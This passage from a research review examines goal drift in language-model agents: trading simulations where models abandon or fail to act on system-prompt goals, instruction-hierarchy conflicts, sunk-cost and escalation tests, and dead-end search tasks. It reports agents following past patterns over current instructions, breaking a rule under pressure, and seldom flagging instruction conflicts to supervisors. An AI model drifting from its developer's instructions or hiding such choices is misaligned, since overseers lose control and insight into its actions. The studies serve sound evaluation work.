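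Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more sceptical and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that we can always describe a goal in more detail. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. The claims agent might want to decide claims under the policy, or to do so before the office closes. But an experimenter could distinguish these two goals by giving the agent a claim that it can't properly decide until tomorrow. Finer descriptions will always remain to be tested, but two descriptions that imply the same action in every situation the agent could face differ only in wording.

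It may also be unclear whether a goal belongs to the model, to one run of it, or to the character it is producing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that context changes a language model's beliefs far more easily than it changes a person's or an animal's. Smolin and Wilder let models begin reasoning, split each run into several copies and compared the copies' beliefs. Beliefs changed enough during reasoning that it was sometimes useful to attribute them to a particular run. The choice of owner is partly a matter of convenience, but researchers can measure whether a goal acquired in one run affects the next.

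Dennett thought it was beyond serious doubt that beliefs and desires describe a real pattern in people's behaviour, but only plausible that a matching pattern exists inside their heads. An agent could similarly behave as if it had a goal without any one part of the model representing that goal, and no experiment in the table would reveal this.

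## When the history and the stated goal point in different directions

The invented figures for the claims agent came from giving it a goal that conflicted with its history. Goal drift researchers have done the same with real models, mostly in a stock-trading simulation. Some models continued the pattern in their history, and others followed the goal in their instructions. Several named the right goal but pursued only part of it.

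### The stock-trading simulation

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, the conference version of their technical report, Arike, Donoway and colleagues had a model manage a fictional hedge fund's portfolio. The system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions at the start of the history, gave the agent one of two goals, either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In each simulated quarter, the agent received a budget and could buy and sell stocks. Stocks that served one goal worked against the other.

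Menon and colleagues, who later reused the simulation, calculated drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T,

where A is the money invested in line with the goal, M is the money invested against it, and T is the total budget. If 70 of 100 units are in line with the goal and the other 30 are against it, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. An agent that follows its goal perfectly scores 0, and one that has gone over entirely to the other goal scores 1. Arike and colleagues used a different score. They compared each run with one in which nothing drew the agent away from its goal, and they added up purchases over the whole run, so early mistakes still counted against an agent that had recovered.

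Arike and colleagues pressured the agent with news of rivals doing better and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but never directly told it to change its goal. They tested four models from 2024. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, all four drifted, with scores of 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. A firmer prompt telling the agent to pursue only that goal removed most of this drift.

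The firmer prompt did not prevent drift when the agent had to switch goals. The instructions told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then cut emissions, and it had to notice for itself when the fund had reached that size. Drift increased with the length of the first phase, which lasted from 2 to 64 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and never drifted in what it bought, but after 64 steps with added pressure it failed to sell most of its old stocks.

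Arike and colleagues suggest that an agent's tendency to repeat its earlier actions could explain both results. Under pressure, an agent can stay on its goal by repeating early actions that were faithful to that goal. After a switch, the same repetition keeps it on the wrong goal. Resisting pressure for thirty steps may therefore be weak evidence that an agent is committed to its goal.

### Distance from the instructions or the pattern of past actions

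Drift increases with a longer first phase, but little of this is because the instructions are further back in the text. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the whole first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower than after a real first phase on all but one measure for one model.

To test pattern-matching, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had written or received from its tools with a meaningless string of characters. An agent that copied this pattern would produce more gibberish and never trade, which counts as maximum drift. Drift scores rose with the number of meaningless turns, and the models that drifted most in the original test tended to do so here too. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. The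 test also shows only that agents can fall into a pattern of empty replies, not that they pick up an old goal from their past actions, because it removed those actions from the history.

In another test, they deleted the history after the first phase but left the agent with the portfolio it had built up. Drift no longer increased with the length of that phase, so something in the record of past actions had caused the increase, not the old stocks or the size of the portfolio. This result doesn't favour pattern continuation over learned self-consistency, though, because deleting the history also deletes everything the agent might have been staying consistent with.

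More recent models have a similar problem when users change their minds. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks in which the user revised or withdrew some requirements along the way. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 59% of the tasks completely when it received the final version in one message, but only 18% after a conversation with many revisions. Length was again not the main cause. In one comparison, the average score was 0.78 for a single message, 0.73 for a conversation without revisions, and 0.47 for an equally long conversation with revisions. The outdated requirements came from the user, so the model could have been following earlier instructions as well as continuing a pattern in its own behavior.

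### Drift inherited from a weaker model

Menon and colleagues ran the original pressure test with the profit goal on seven newer models, counting thinking and standard versions separately. The newest dated from late 2025. All seven showed almost no drift over 30 steps, while GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after 30 steps in which it had drifted towards low-emission stocks. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the pressure when run on their own, generally drifted further. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the profit goal. Results varied a lot between runs of the same model. Every run also began from the same GPT-4o-mini history, so a different history might have produced a different ranking.

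Qwen3-235B continued the purchases in its history and also expressed a purpose for them. In one run it praised a renewable-energy holding for reinforcing "our commitment to sustainability", although its instructions were to ignore emissions completely. We would expect this from a model that infers from the text what its author wants. It is harder to explain by literal copying, which would reproduce the trades without needing a purpose behind them.

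### Buying correctly and failing to sell

Menon and colleagues also repeated the goal-switching test with low emissions as the temporary goal and profit as the final one. Most of the newer models correctly identified when to switch. In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini completed a 32-step first phase and ten further steps before another model took over, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within the next ten steps. Most of the others named the right goal and spent each new budget on profitable stocks, but did not sell the low-emission stocks they already held.

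This happened even though the system prompt told the agent to put its whole budget, including earlier investments, into stocks that suited the current phase. In a run where Qwen3-235B had completed the first phase itself, it correctly identified the current phase as the profit phase and called two old holdings "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

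The drift score makes this failure look larger after a long first phase. Suppose an agent invests 10 units per quarter, prices never change and it never sells. After 32 quarters of low-emission purchases and 10 of profitable ones, it holds 320 units of the old kind and 100 of the new, so its drift is 320/420, or 76%. With a first phase of 16 quarters, its drift would be 160/260, or 62%. Both agents bought the right stocks every quarter after the switch and made the same mistake of keeping the old ones. Menon and colleagues found more drift after 32 steps than after 16, but this arithmetic could explain some of the difference.

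In a second setting, the agent ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. It had instructions to put insured patients first regardless of their condition, while reports of deaths and complaints created pressure to put the sickest first. Drift was the share of insured-uninsured pairs in which the agent put the uninsured patient first. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs, so one mistake gives a score of 0.25.

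Inherited drift was much weaker here. In the pressure test, only Qwen3-235B drifted much after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, and in the switching test, only Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Another possible reason is that patients come and go, so old decisions leave the agent less to undo. "Drift" is also an odd word for what this test measures, since an agent scores worse for moving a dying uninsured patient to the front than for leaving them waiting.

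### Reversing the goal

The inherited histories were off-policy, since another model wrote them. In the goal-reversal test, each model instead continued from its own 15 steps of trading for profit, after the system prompt changed the goal to low emissions. Menon and colleagues counted a model as switched if its average drift from the profit goal was above 0.8 over the next ten steps. In-between results were very rare.

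The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably and immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. In one run, Sonnet ranked the available stocks by expected growth and put its whole budget into two oil companies, without mentioning emissions.

With thinking turned on, Sonnet usually switched. In one run it wrote "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and decided to sell all its high-emission stocks. It had in fact followed its instructions until the researchers rewrote them, but nothing in the text recorded the change, so its earlier purchases would look wrong from the start. Sonnet responded as an agent committed to the stated goal should, whereas an agent disposed to act in line with its past conduct should have explained those purchases away or tried to justify them.

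But thinking was neither necessary nor sufficient. Standard Gemini switched without it, and Sonnet drifted considerably in the 32-step goal-switching test with or without it. One possible reason is that the conflict in the reversal was obvious to an agent that reread its instructions, while the switching test also required the agent to keep track of which phase it was in and then rebuild its portfolio.

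Failing this test is good evidence that a model's own history can outweigh its current instructions, but two features of the test make the cause less clear. First, the system prompt told agents to reason out loud before each decision, so a history could contain many statements of the profit goal as well as profitable trades. The models that failed may have been following those statements rather than the pattern of trades. Second, the emails and news after the reversal pressed the agent towards profit, as did its history. Running the test without this pressure, or with the agent's reasoning deleted from the first 15 steps, would show how much each contributed.

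### Unclear prompts, weak priority and existing preferences

Menon and colleagues considered causes of drift other than the history, including that the prompt had not made clear that the agent should also reinvest its old holdings. Using the runs inherited from GPT-4o-mini, they compared prompts with and without a sentence saying so. With the sentence, GPT-5-mini went from imperfect to consistently faithful. The other models improved slightly or not at all, and standard Gemini got marginally worse. Unclear wording therefore explains much of GPT-5-mini's drift but little of the other models' drift.

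Another possible cause is that a model gives too little priority to the system prompt. Developers usually intend it to outrank the user's messages, an arrangement known as the instruction hierarchy. Menon and colleagues tested this by setting profit as the goal in the system prompt, then adding a user message that asked for low emissions instead.

| Model | After GPT-4o-mini's drift | After its own goal was reversed | System prompt against user |
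|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Switched | Followed the system prompt in every run |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted further | Did not switch | Next best at following the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifted further | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Usually named the goal but pursued it poorly | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
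| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Did not switch | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Usually named the goal but pursued it poorly | Usually switched | Better than without thinking |

Menon and colleagues conclude that how well a model follows the instruction hierarchy poorly predicts whether it resists drift. If weak adherence to the hierarchy caused drift, Qwen3-235B should have been among the most reliable models, and Gemini should have failed the reversal test. The conclusion makes sense because a user's message is an instruction and a record of past trades is not, so a model could rank instructions perfectly and still follow the pattern in the record.

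Priority also seems to depend on how the instructions reach the model. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models with conflicting instructions. Every Qwen model tested, all smaller than Qwen3-235B, usually followed later messages over a conflicting instruction at the start of the system message. When both instructions were in one message, the models usually followed the first. By a keyword count, fewer than 3% of replies mentioned the conflict, so a supervisor would seldom learn that the agent had chosen between two goals.

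Models may also drift because they already prefer one of the goals. Some of the same researchers gave coding agents 12 requests in a row and a rule in the system prompt that favoured one value over another (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*). One rule told GPT-5 mini to skip a repeated security check to save time, while comments in the code urged it to run the check. The model followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model drifted little.

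The literal pattern view does not easily explain this result. GPT-5 mini's early actions all complied with the rule, so on that view its history should have kept it compliant. The comments accumulated during the run and appealed to something the model already favoured.

An existing preference for low emissions can't easily explain the failures in the reversal test, where Qwen3-235B and Sonnet had to switch from profit to low emissions. The 2024 models drifted more readily towards low emissions than towards profit, and Sonnet chose low emissions when a user asked for them. If Qwen3-235B and Sonnet shared that preference, the switch should have been easier for them. The preference may instead have contributed to the drift inherited from GPT-4o-mini, which was also towards low emissions. Menon and colleagues ran the user-message test in only one direction, so we can't tell whether Gemini and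 Sonnet were deferring to the user or choosing the goal they preferred. Repeating the test with the goals swapped would settle this.

### What each view explains

Pattern continuation, in its broader form, best explains the behavior of Qwen3-235B, which kept to the goal implied by its history whether it or another model had written that history. It also explains why deleting the history stopped drift from growing with the length of the first phase. Goal commitment best fits GPT-5.1, which followed the current goal whether the history was its own or another model's. But a model that predicts the text of an always-obedient author would do the same.

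The case for learned self-consistency is weaker, because none of these experiments varied the agent's persona or told it that someone else had made the earlier trades. The broader idea of a stable character helps explain GPT-5 mini's preference for security, since a careful assistant would plausibly care about security. But that trait led the model to depart from its past conduct, so staying in character can require an agent to act against its own record.

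### Stating the right goal and acting on the old one

None of the views easily explains an agent that names the right goal and buys the right stocks but keeps the wrong ones. An agent that literally copied its history would have kept buying low-emission stocks. An agent trying to be consistent with its past should have defended its old holdings, but Qwen3-235B called them poor investments. An agent committed to profit should have sold those holdings.

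When Arike and colleagues asked agents built on the 2024 models at the end of a run what goal they were following, those whose trades had drifted more were also more likely to name a different goal or a mixture of the two. The gap between what the newer models say and what they do therefore needs its own explanation.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses the term "response realization failure" for cases where a model's reasoning correctly decides which instruction to follow but its answer doesn't follow it. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that such failures made up 81 to 98% of the errors it analysed in six of seven models. However, it analysed only answers that satisfied neither of two conflicting requests, so these models had failed at the right task rather than returned to the wrong one.

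A model can also fail to act on what it knows when its past actions aren't influencing it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, put GPT-OSS-20B in the same kind of key-and-door grid that Arghal and colleagues used, but gave it no record of its earlier moves. They used probes to estimate what the model believed about its situation, inferred from its choices which positions it valued, and calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model moved without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. In three cases they describe, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

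Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a gap of this kind in a game where a model repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown payoffs. They had Gemma2 27B calculate which button to press using a standard formula that gives credit for trying new ones. The model identified the right button 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it pressed the best of those it had already tried. Simple repetition doesn't explain this, because when one button dominated the history, the model chose it only 14% of the time, compared with 96% for a version with 2 billion parameters.

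So an agent that fails to sell may no longer be pursuing the old goal. It may have adopted the new goal only for the decision it faces each quarter, which is how to spend the new budget, and have no routine for revisiting old decisions. It had little reason to sell anything during the first phase, so its history would show many purchases and few sales. On this account, the goal determines what the agent buys, while the pattern in its history determines which kinds of action it considers. A claims agent that never reopened closed claims would have a similarly limited goal.

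An experimenter could test this by having the simulation sell the whole portfolio at the start of each quarter, so that the agent had to decide again what to buy. If it put all the money into profitable stocks, then it had kept the low-emission stocks before only because it wasn't in the habit of selling. If it bought the low-emission stocks back, the old goal or its earlier choices would still be influencing its decisions, whatever goal it stated.

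## How far the sunk-cost effect carries over from people to models

The trading agents that named the right goal but kept their old stocks behaved a little like human investors, who often hold on to a bad investment because of what they paid for it. This tendency to continue something because of money, effort or time already spent is called the sunk-cost effect. Under standard economic theory, only future costs and benefits should affect the decision. If models have learned this habit from human writing, it gives an agent another reason to stay on task, one that should grow stronger with every step the agent takes.

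### The effect in people

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ski trip to Wisconsin, and that they expected to enjoy the Wisconsin trip more. They were then told that the trips fell on the same weekend and that neither could be refunded. Only 28 of 61 students chose Wisconsin.

They also tested people who had spent real money. A university theatre sold season tickets to its first 60 buyers at a randomly assigned price of $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, buyers who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, while the two discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. Over the last five plays, the groups no longer differed significantly.

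The largest effect came from a story about an airline company developing a plane that radar can't detect, just as a rival begins selling a faster and more economical one. When the company had invested $10 million and the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 people would pay to finish it. When the company had spent nothing and an employee suggested building such a plane with the last $1 million of research funds, only 10 of 60 agreed. People who read the first version also gave the plane a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% among those who read the second.

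### Why people do it

In 1976, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw published a classic experiment on escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action. Business students played an executive dividing a company's research money between two divisions. They put the most into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The usual explanation is self-justification, in which people carry on because stopping would mean admitting their first decision was a mistake. Cognitive dissonance theory offers a similar account, though Arkes and Blumer thought it added little.

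Their explanation was that people don't want to appear wasteful. In one of their stories, someone has cooked two identical frozen dinners, which cost $3 and $5, and must throw one away. Most respondents had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one.

Arkes and Blumer found mixed evidence that personal responsibility matters. People were less willing to finish the plane when the story was about someone else's company (37 of 58). But when the ski trips were prizes, so that the winner had no sunk cost, 44 of 86 people still chose Michigan, about the same share as before. This casts doubt on the original ski result, because people may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip. Past actions in an agent's history can carry information just as past spending can.

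Prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses, suggests another cause. It holds that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose that losing x dollars feels like −√x, that going to a football game in a blizzard is as unpleasant as losing $16, and that the game itself gives 4 units of pleasure. Someone with a free ticket would be indifferent, because 4 − √16 = 0. For someone who had paid $9 for the ticket, the comparison is

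going: 4 − √(16 + 9) = −1,
staying at home: −√9 = −3.

So the person who paid goes to the game. This explanation works only if they still count the $9 as a loss. According to prospect theory, people also find a sure loss especially unpleasant, and abandoning a project makes the loss certain.

Finally, people may continue because a project is nearly complete. This can be sensible, since finishing a project usually costs less than starting one, but it makes the plane story harder to interpret. In the first comparison, people might have thought a $1 million plane would be a poor product. Arkes and Blumer therefore raised the new plane's budget to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 people said they would build it. But building it now cost ten times as much as finishing the old one, so both comparisons changed more than the money already spent.

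### How well the human findings have held up

Later attempts to reproduce Staw's result have had limited success, though researchers testing models often treat it as settled. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one mixed result and one failure. The failure is *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), in which 365 people invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's findings.

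Cleaner evidence for the sunk-cost effect itself comes from *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), in which people worked for a lottery ticket and were then offered a plainly better one in exchange. About 23% kept the worse ticket. Only about a third of this was due to the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it.

An agent mostly invests steps rather than money, and the sunk-cost effect in people may be weaker for investments other than money. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) revisits a 2001 study by Soman that found a weaker effect for time than for money.

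### A model as the investor

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports 6,500 trials of OpenAI's o4-mini, based on Staw's experiment. In the first study, the model put $10 million into one of two divisions, received the company's results for the next five years, and then split another $20 million between the two divisions. In other trials, a predecessor had made the first investment.

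After poor results, the model gave the original division an average of $4.65 million if it had chosen the division itself, and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. Staw's participants showed the opposite pattern. After good results, the model gave the division just over $14 million in both cases.

The difference between $4.65 million and $5.18 million is small and may not be due to responsibility for the first choice. When the model had made that choice, it also read that senior managers were watching it and its job depended on sound judgement, which could have made it more cautious. The main finding is that the model backed whichever division had better prospects, as people did in Białek and colleagues' replication. This result also counts against a simple form of learned self-consistency, which predicts that the model will favour its own earlier choice.

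In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. It never supported putting more money into a failing division, but it also supported only 12.6% of proposals to move money out of one and only 5.6% of proposals to reinvest in a division that had done well. These answers don't suggest good judgement about when to stop.

### Peers, and a character with money at stake

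The model behaved very differently in the other two studies. In one, two copies of o4-mini exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding what to do about a failing investment. They escalated in 249 of 251 trials when they were equals, and in 115 of 249 when one was in charge and the other only advised.

Some of this study's reported figures are inconsistent. Barkett and colleagues report that one division received an average share of 46.2% in one group and 99.2% in the other, identical to the escalation rates, but they give an overall average of 48.7%. Because the groups are nearly equal in size, the overall average should be about 73%. They also say chance would predict about 68 escalations per group, although the total of 364 implies about 182. Two copies of a model might well reinforce each other's errors, since each reads the other's proposals as part of its history, but other researchers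 should repeat the study before anyone relies on the 99.2%.

In the last study, the model played a vice-president who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was now declining while a competing one was gaining momentum. The vice-president had stock options that depended on the declining division, and also faced a divorce, a child's college fees and the possible loss of their job and reputation. The model gave the declining division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in more than 97% of trials.

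Barkett and colleagues interpret this as escalation caused by the character's identity. But someone whose stock options depend on a division has a reason to fund it even if they had no part in the earlier spending. The prompt also described a leader confronting sunk costs, which gives the model a cue about the kind of story to continue. A model with no tendency to keep funding something because of past spending could produce these figures by playing the character well.

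The study had no control group, so we can't tell whether the twenty years of support mattered. An experimenter could keep the character and remove the stock options, or keep the options and make the character a newcomer. The experimenter could also ask the model, still in character, which division would earn the company more. If it named the growing division and then funded the declining one, it would be portraying a conflict of interest rather than misjudging the investment.

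A company that gave its agent a detailed professional identity and a stake in one project might get similar decisions even if the model was only playing a role. But whether the model is role-playing or has a deeper bias matters for predicting when agents will persist. A model that only plays such characters should stop escalating when it gets a different role, while one that weighs sunk costs should escalate in any role.

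### Recognising a famous experiment

Models' training data also includes accounts of these experiments. Barkett and colleagues kept many details of Staw's original, including investments dated 1967 and 1972, so o4-mini may have recognised the test and given the answer textbooks recommend. That would also differ from human behaviour, since Arkes and Blumer found that students who had learned about sunk costs in an economics class chose the more expensive ski trip about as often as students who had never taken economics.

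In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tried to separate recognizing a sunk-cost problem from showing the bias. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, textbook sunk-cost problems and new ones about invented projects. Some prompts named the effect, and others presented the problem as routine work. The model had an agreeable persona, a disagreeable one or none. Bose collected 160 responses for each of the 12 combinations.

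Mentioning a past investment made no difference in nine combinations and changed the rate of continuing by less than two percentage points in the other three. Bose puts the human effect at about 35 points. This model did sometimes act like a typical experimental subject when the prompt named the experiment, though not for sunk costs. When a prompt described the task as a replication of Asch's conformity experiment, the model agreed with an obviously wrong majority 83.3% of the time, compared with 0% without that description.

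However, the problems stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. If the model would almost never continue after reading this, a small bias from past spending would not show up. A better test would make the two options nearly equal, so that a small bias could change the choice.

Other evidence on models is mixed. Bose cites tests of eight models that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects, but *CogBias* (2026) cites work by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even though the expected value favoured stopping. Both sets of results come from written scenarios in which the model makes one or two decisions. In a long task, an agent has a record of its earlier work and may not be prompted to reconsider.

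### Abandoning a half-full net

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested persistence over 300 rounds of a fishing game. The player fills nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, and each net holds only one kind. Filling a net earns a point, but switching to a different animal empties it. Every round brings a new offer for each kind. The offers change gradually with occasional large jumps, so emptying the net and starting again is sometimes the better choice.

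The researchers estimated each player's indifference point, the value of switching at which the player was equally likely to switch or stay. An ideal player has an indifference point of zero, and a positive value means the player stays too long.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
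| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched too readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, switched in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each of those, so the researchers could not calculate an indifference point for it.

The animals already in a net bring the player closer to the next point, so they are not a sunk cost. Suppose a full net holds 33 animals and the offers stay at 4 crabs or 8 fish per round. With 20 crabs in the net, finishing takes four rounds and starting again with fish takes five, so the player should continue. With 5 crabs, finishing takes seven rounds and starting again takes five, so the player should switch. The ideal strategy takes this progress into account. A player could fall short of that strategy by overvaluing what is in the net, but also by misjudging future offers or repeating its last choice.

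Sonnet's behaviour is especially hard to explain by past investment. Molinaro and colleagues describe it as practically fixating on one goal. If it also chose the same animal each time it began an empty net, it was persisting even when it had no progress to lose. A long list of identical choices in its history would explain this better. The same model, run without thinking, also failed to change goals in the stock-trading reversal test.

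Similar scores can also have different causes. Qwen stayed with its choices about as much as people did, but it chose worse alternatives when it switched, and it filled fewer nets. Gemini resembled people on every measure, but the human data were public, so the researchers can't rule out that its training data included them.

### Ten steps down a dead end

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether a record of unproductive work keeps an agent from changing its approach. They built 200 small collections of documents about fictional people and organisations, each with a question the agent could answer by following a trail through four documents. One question asks which organisation the curator of an event founded. The right trail goes through the curator, while another goes through the event's organising committee to a company unrelated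 to the answer.

The agent could search the collection and open documents, with a limit of 12 actions. Some runs started with a prefilled history of ten searches along the wrong trail. Others started with ten searches for unrelated documents, with the same number of results and nearly the same length of text. The prefilled searches did not count toward the 12 actions. The researchers counted the agent as having switched if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the right trail.

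| Model | No history | Ten neutral steps | Ten dead-end steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 100% | 87% | 23.5% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 100% | 96.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

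The neutral history makes it possible to divide the total effect into two parts. If p₀, p_N and p_D are the rates of switching after no history, a neutral history and a dead-end history, then

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D).

Part of the drop comes from having any history of that length, and the rest comes from what the dead-end history contains. For Qwen3-Next, length accounts for 13 points of the 76.5-point drop and content for the other 63.5. For the next seven models in the table, content accounts for the whole drop, which ranges from 3.6 to 17.4 points. MiniMax M2.5 always switched, so it showed no drop.

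These results show that unproductive work can keep an agent from switching, but not that the agent stays because of the effort it has already spent. The dead-end history also contained names that the agent could search for next. Nothing in it indicated that the trail was a dead end, and the user's next message asked the agent to continue where it had left off. An agent committed to finding the answer might reasonably follow these leads, and one continuing a pattern would make another similar search. The neutral steps contained no comparable leads. Qwen3-Next already switched much less after only two dead-end steps, when it had spent very little effort.

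### Whose work it was

Xiao and Yu also gave agents a short list of the dead-end steps, described as either the agent's own work or another assistant's. If agents were justifying their own decisions, as Staw thought people did, they should switch less often when told the work was theirs. Xiao and Yu found no such effect in any of the ten models they tested this way, and for eight of them they could rule out a difference of more than five points in either direction. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when told the work was another assistant's, the opposite of what self-justification predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

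This doesn't rule out every kind of sunk-cost effect. Someone who dislikes waste might also continue a colleague's project, as many of Arkes and Blumer's participants did with a project at a company that wasn't theirs. Telling the agent that it did the work may also be a weak substitute for having it do the work.

In an exploratory version, the agents did the unproductive work themselves. The researchers made the first five searches return results favouring the dead end, then let the search tool work normally. All of this counted towards the same limit of 12 actions, and many runs ended before the sixth search. Qwen3-Next reached that search in only 25 of its 200 runs, but switched in 24 of them. Claude Opus 5 reached it in 199 of 200 runs and switched in 85% of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached it in 76 runs and switched in only about half.

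Qwen3-Next rarely left the dead end after a prefilled history but nearly always left it after doing the work itself, while Haiku did the reverse. We can't conclude that their own work affects these models differently, because the runs that continued past the fifth search may not be typical and the agents had fewer actions left. But the contrast is a reason not to treat Qwen3-Next's 23.5% as its normal rate of changing course.

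### Testing for the weight of past costs

A model can therefore be slow to change course even when past costs don't affect its decision. To show that they do, an experimenter would have to vary those costs while keeping the agent's leads, progress and future options the same.

Suppose the claims agent has paid a surveyor to find where the slow leak began, and the surveyor found nothing. The agent can either pay for a second visit or decide the claim on the evidence it has. One history gives the first fee as $50 and another gives it as $5,000, with nothing else changed. After many such cases with different prospects, the experimenter could fit the agent's choices with

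log-odds of a second visit = α + β × expected net benefit + γ × first fee.

An agent that ignores past costs has γ = 0. If β were 0.01 per dollar and γ were 0.001, a past dollar would have a tenth of the influence of a future one. After paying $5,000 for the first visit, the agent would be as willing to order another with an expected loss of $500 as it would be to order a break-even one after a free first visit.

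The fee could still affect the choice for other reasons. A high fee might suggest that the claim is important, so the history should say that the company set the fee by lottery. The number itself might also influence the model, and the experimenter could check this by showing the same $5,000 as the price of something unrelated. If a second visit became more likely only when the money had been spent on the first, the agent would be weighing a sunk cost. The experimenter could then attribute the first visit to another handler to see whether the agent was justifying its own decision.

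Ronayne and colleagues' lottery experiment could be adapted to test the effect of effort on agents. An agent would do either two or twenty steps of work to earn one option, then be offered another that was better in every respect. Researchers would replace the record of the work with a summary that was identical in both cases except for the number of steps. If the agent kept the worse option more often after twenty steps, it would be responding to the amount of work, since the summary would give it no additional leads to follow or actions to copy.

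## How far cognitive dissonance carries over from people to models

An agent could also stay on task because it has come to agree with what it has done. The claims agent might reread its denials and conclude that counting from the day of the damage was the right reading. Psychologists have studied this kind of change in people since the 1950s, mostly as an effect of cognitive dissonance, and in 2025 some of them reported it in GPT-4o. If models do change their views to match their actions, that would give the learned self-consistency explanation some of the experimental support it has lacked.

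### Discomfort or inference

Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people find holding conflicting thoughts unpleasant and relieve the discomfort by changing one of them. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* gives the example of a smoker who learns that smoking is dangerous. Instead of quitting, the smoker may question the evidence or think of a 90-year-old grandmother who chain-smokes.

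In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a long, dull task that included turning pegs on a board, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to tell a small lie but $1 was not, so people paid $1 could reduce the conflict between what they had said and what they believed by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad.

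Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. In the induced-compliance experiment, people write an essay for a position they oppose. The experimenter tells some of them to write it and reminds others that they are free to refuse. Dissonance theory predicts that those who felt free will move further towards the position, since they can't blame the experimenter.

Daryl Bem thought the effect could be explained without discomfort. In his self-perception theory, people infer their own attitudes much as an outsider would, from what they did and the circumstances. An outsider would guess that someone paid $20 to praise a dull task probably did it for the money, but that someone paid $1 may well have meant it, so the theory makes the same prediction as Festinger's. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* describes a later compromise, in which self-perception explains cases where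 a person's attitude is vague and dissonance explains cases where the act clearly contradicts the attitude.

### What happened in 39 laboratories

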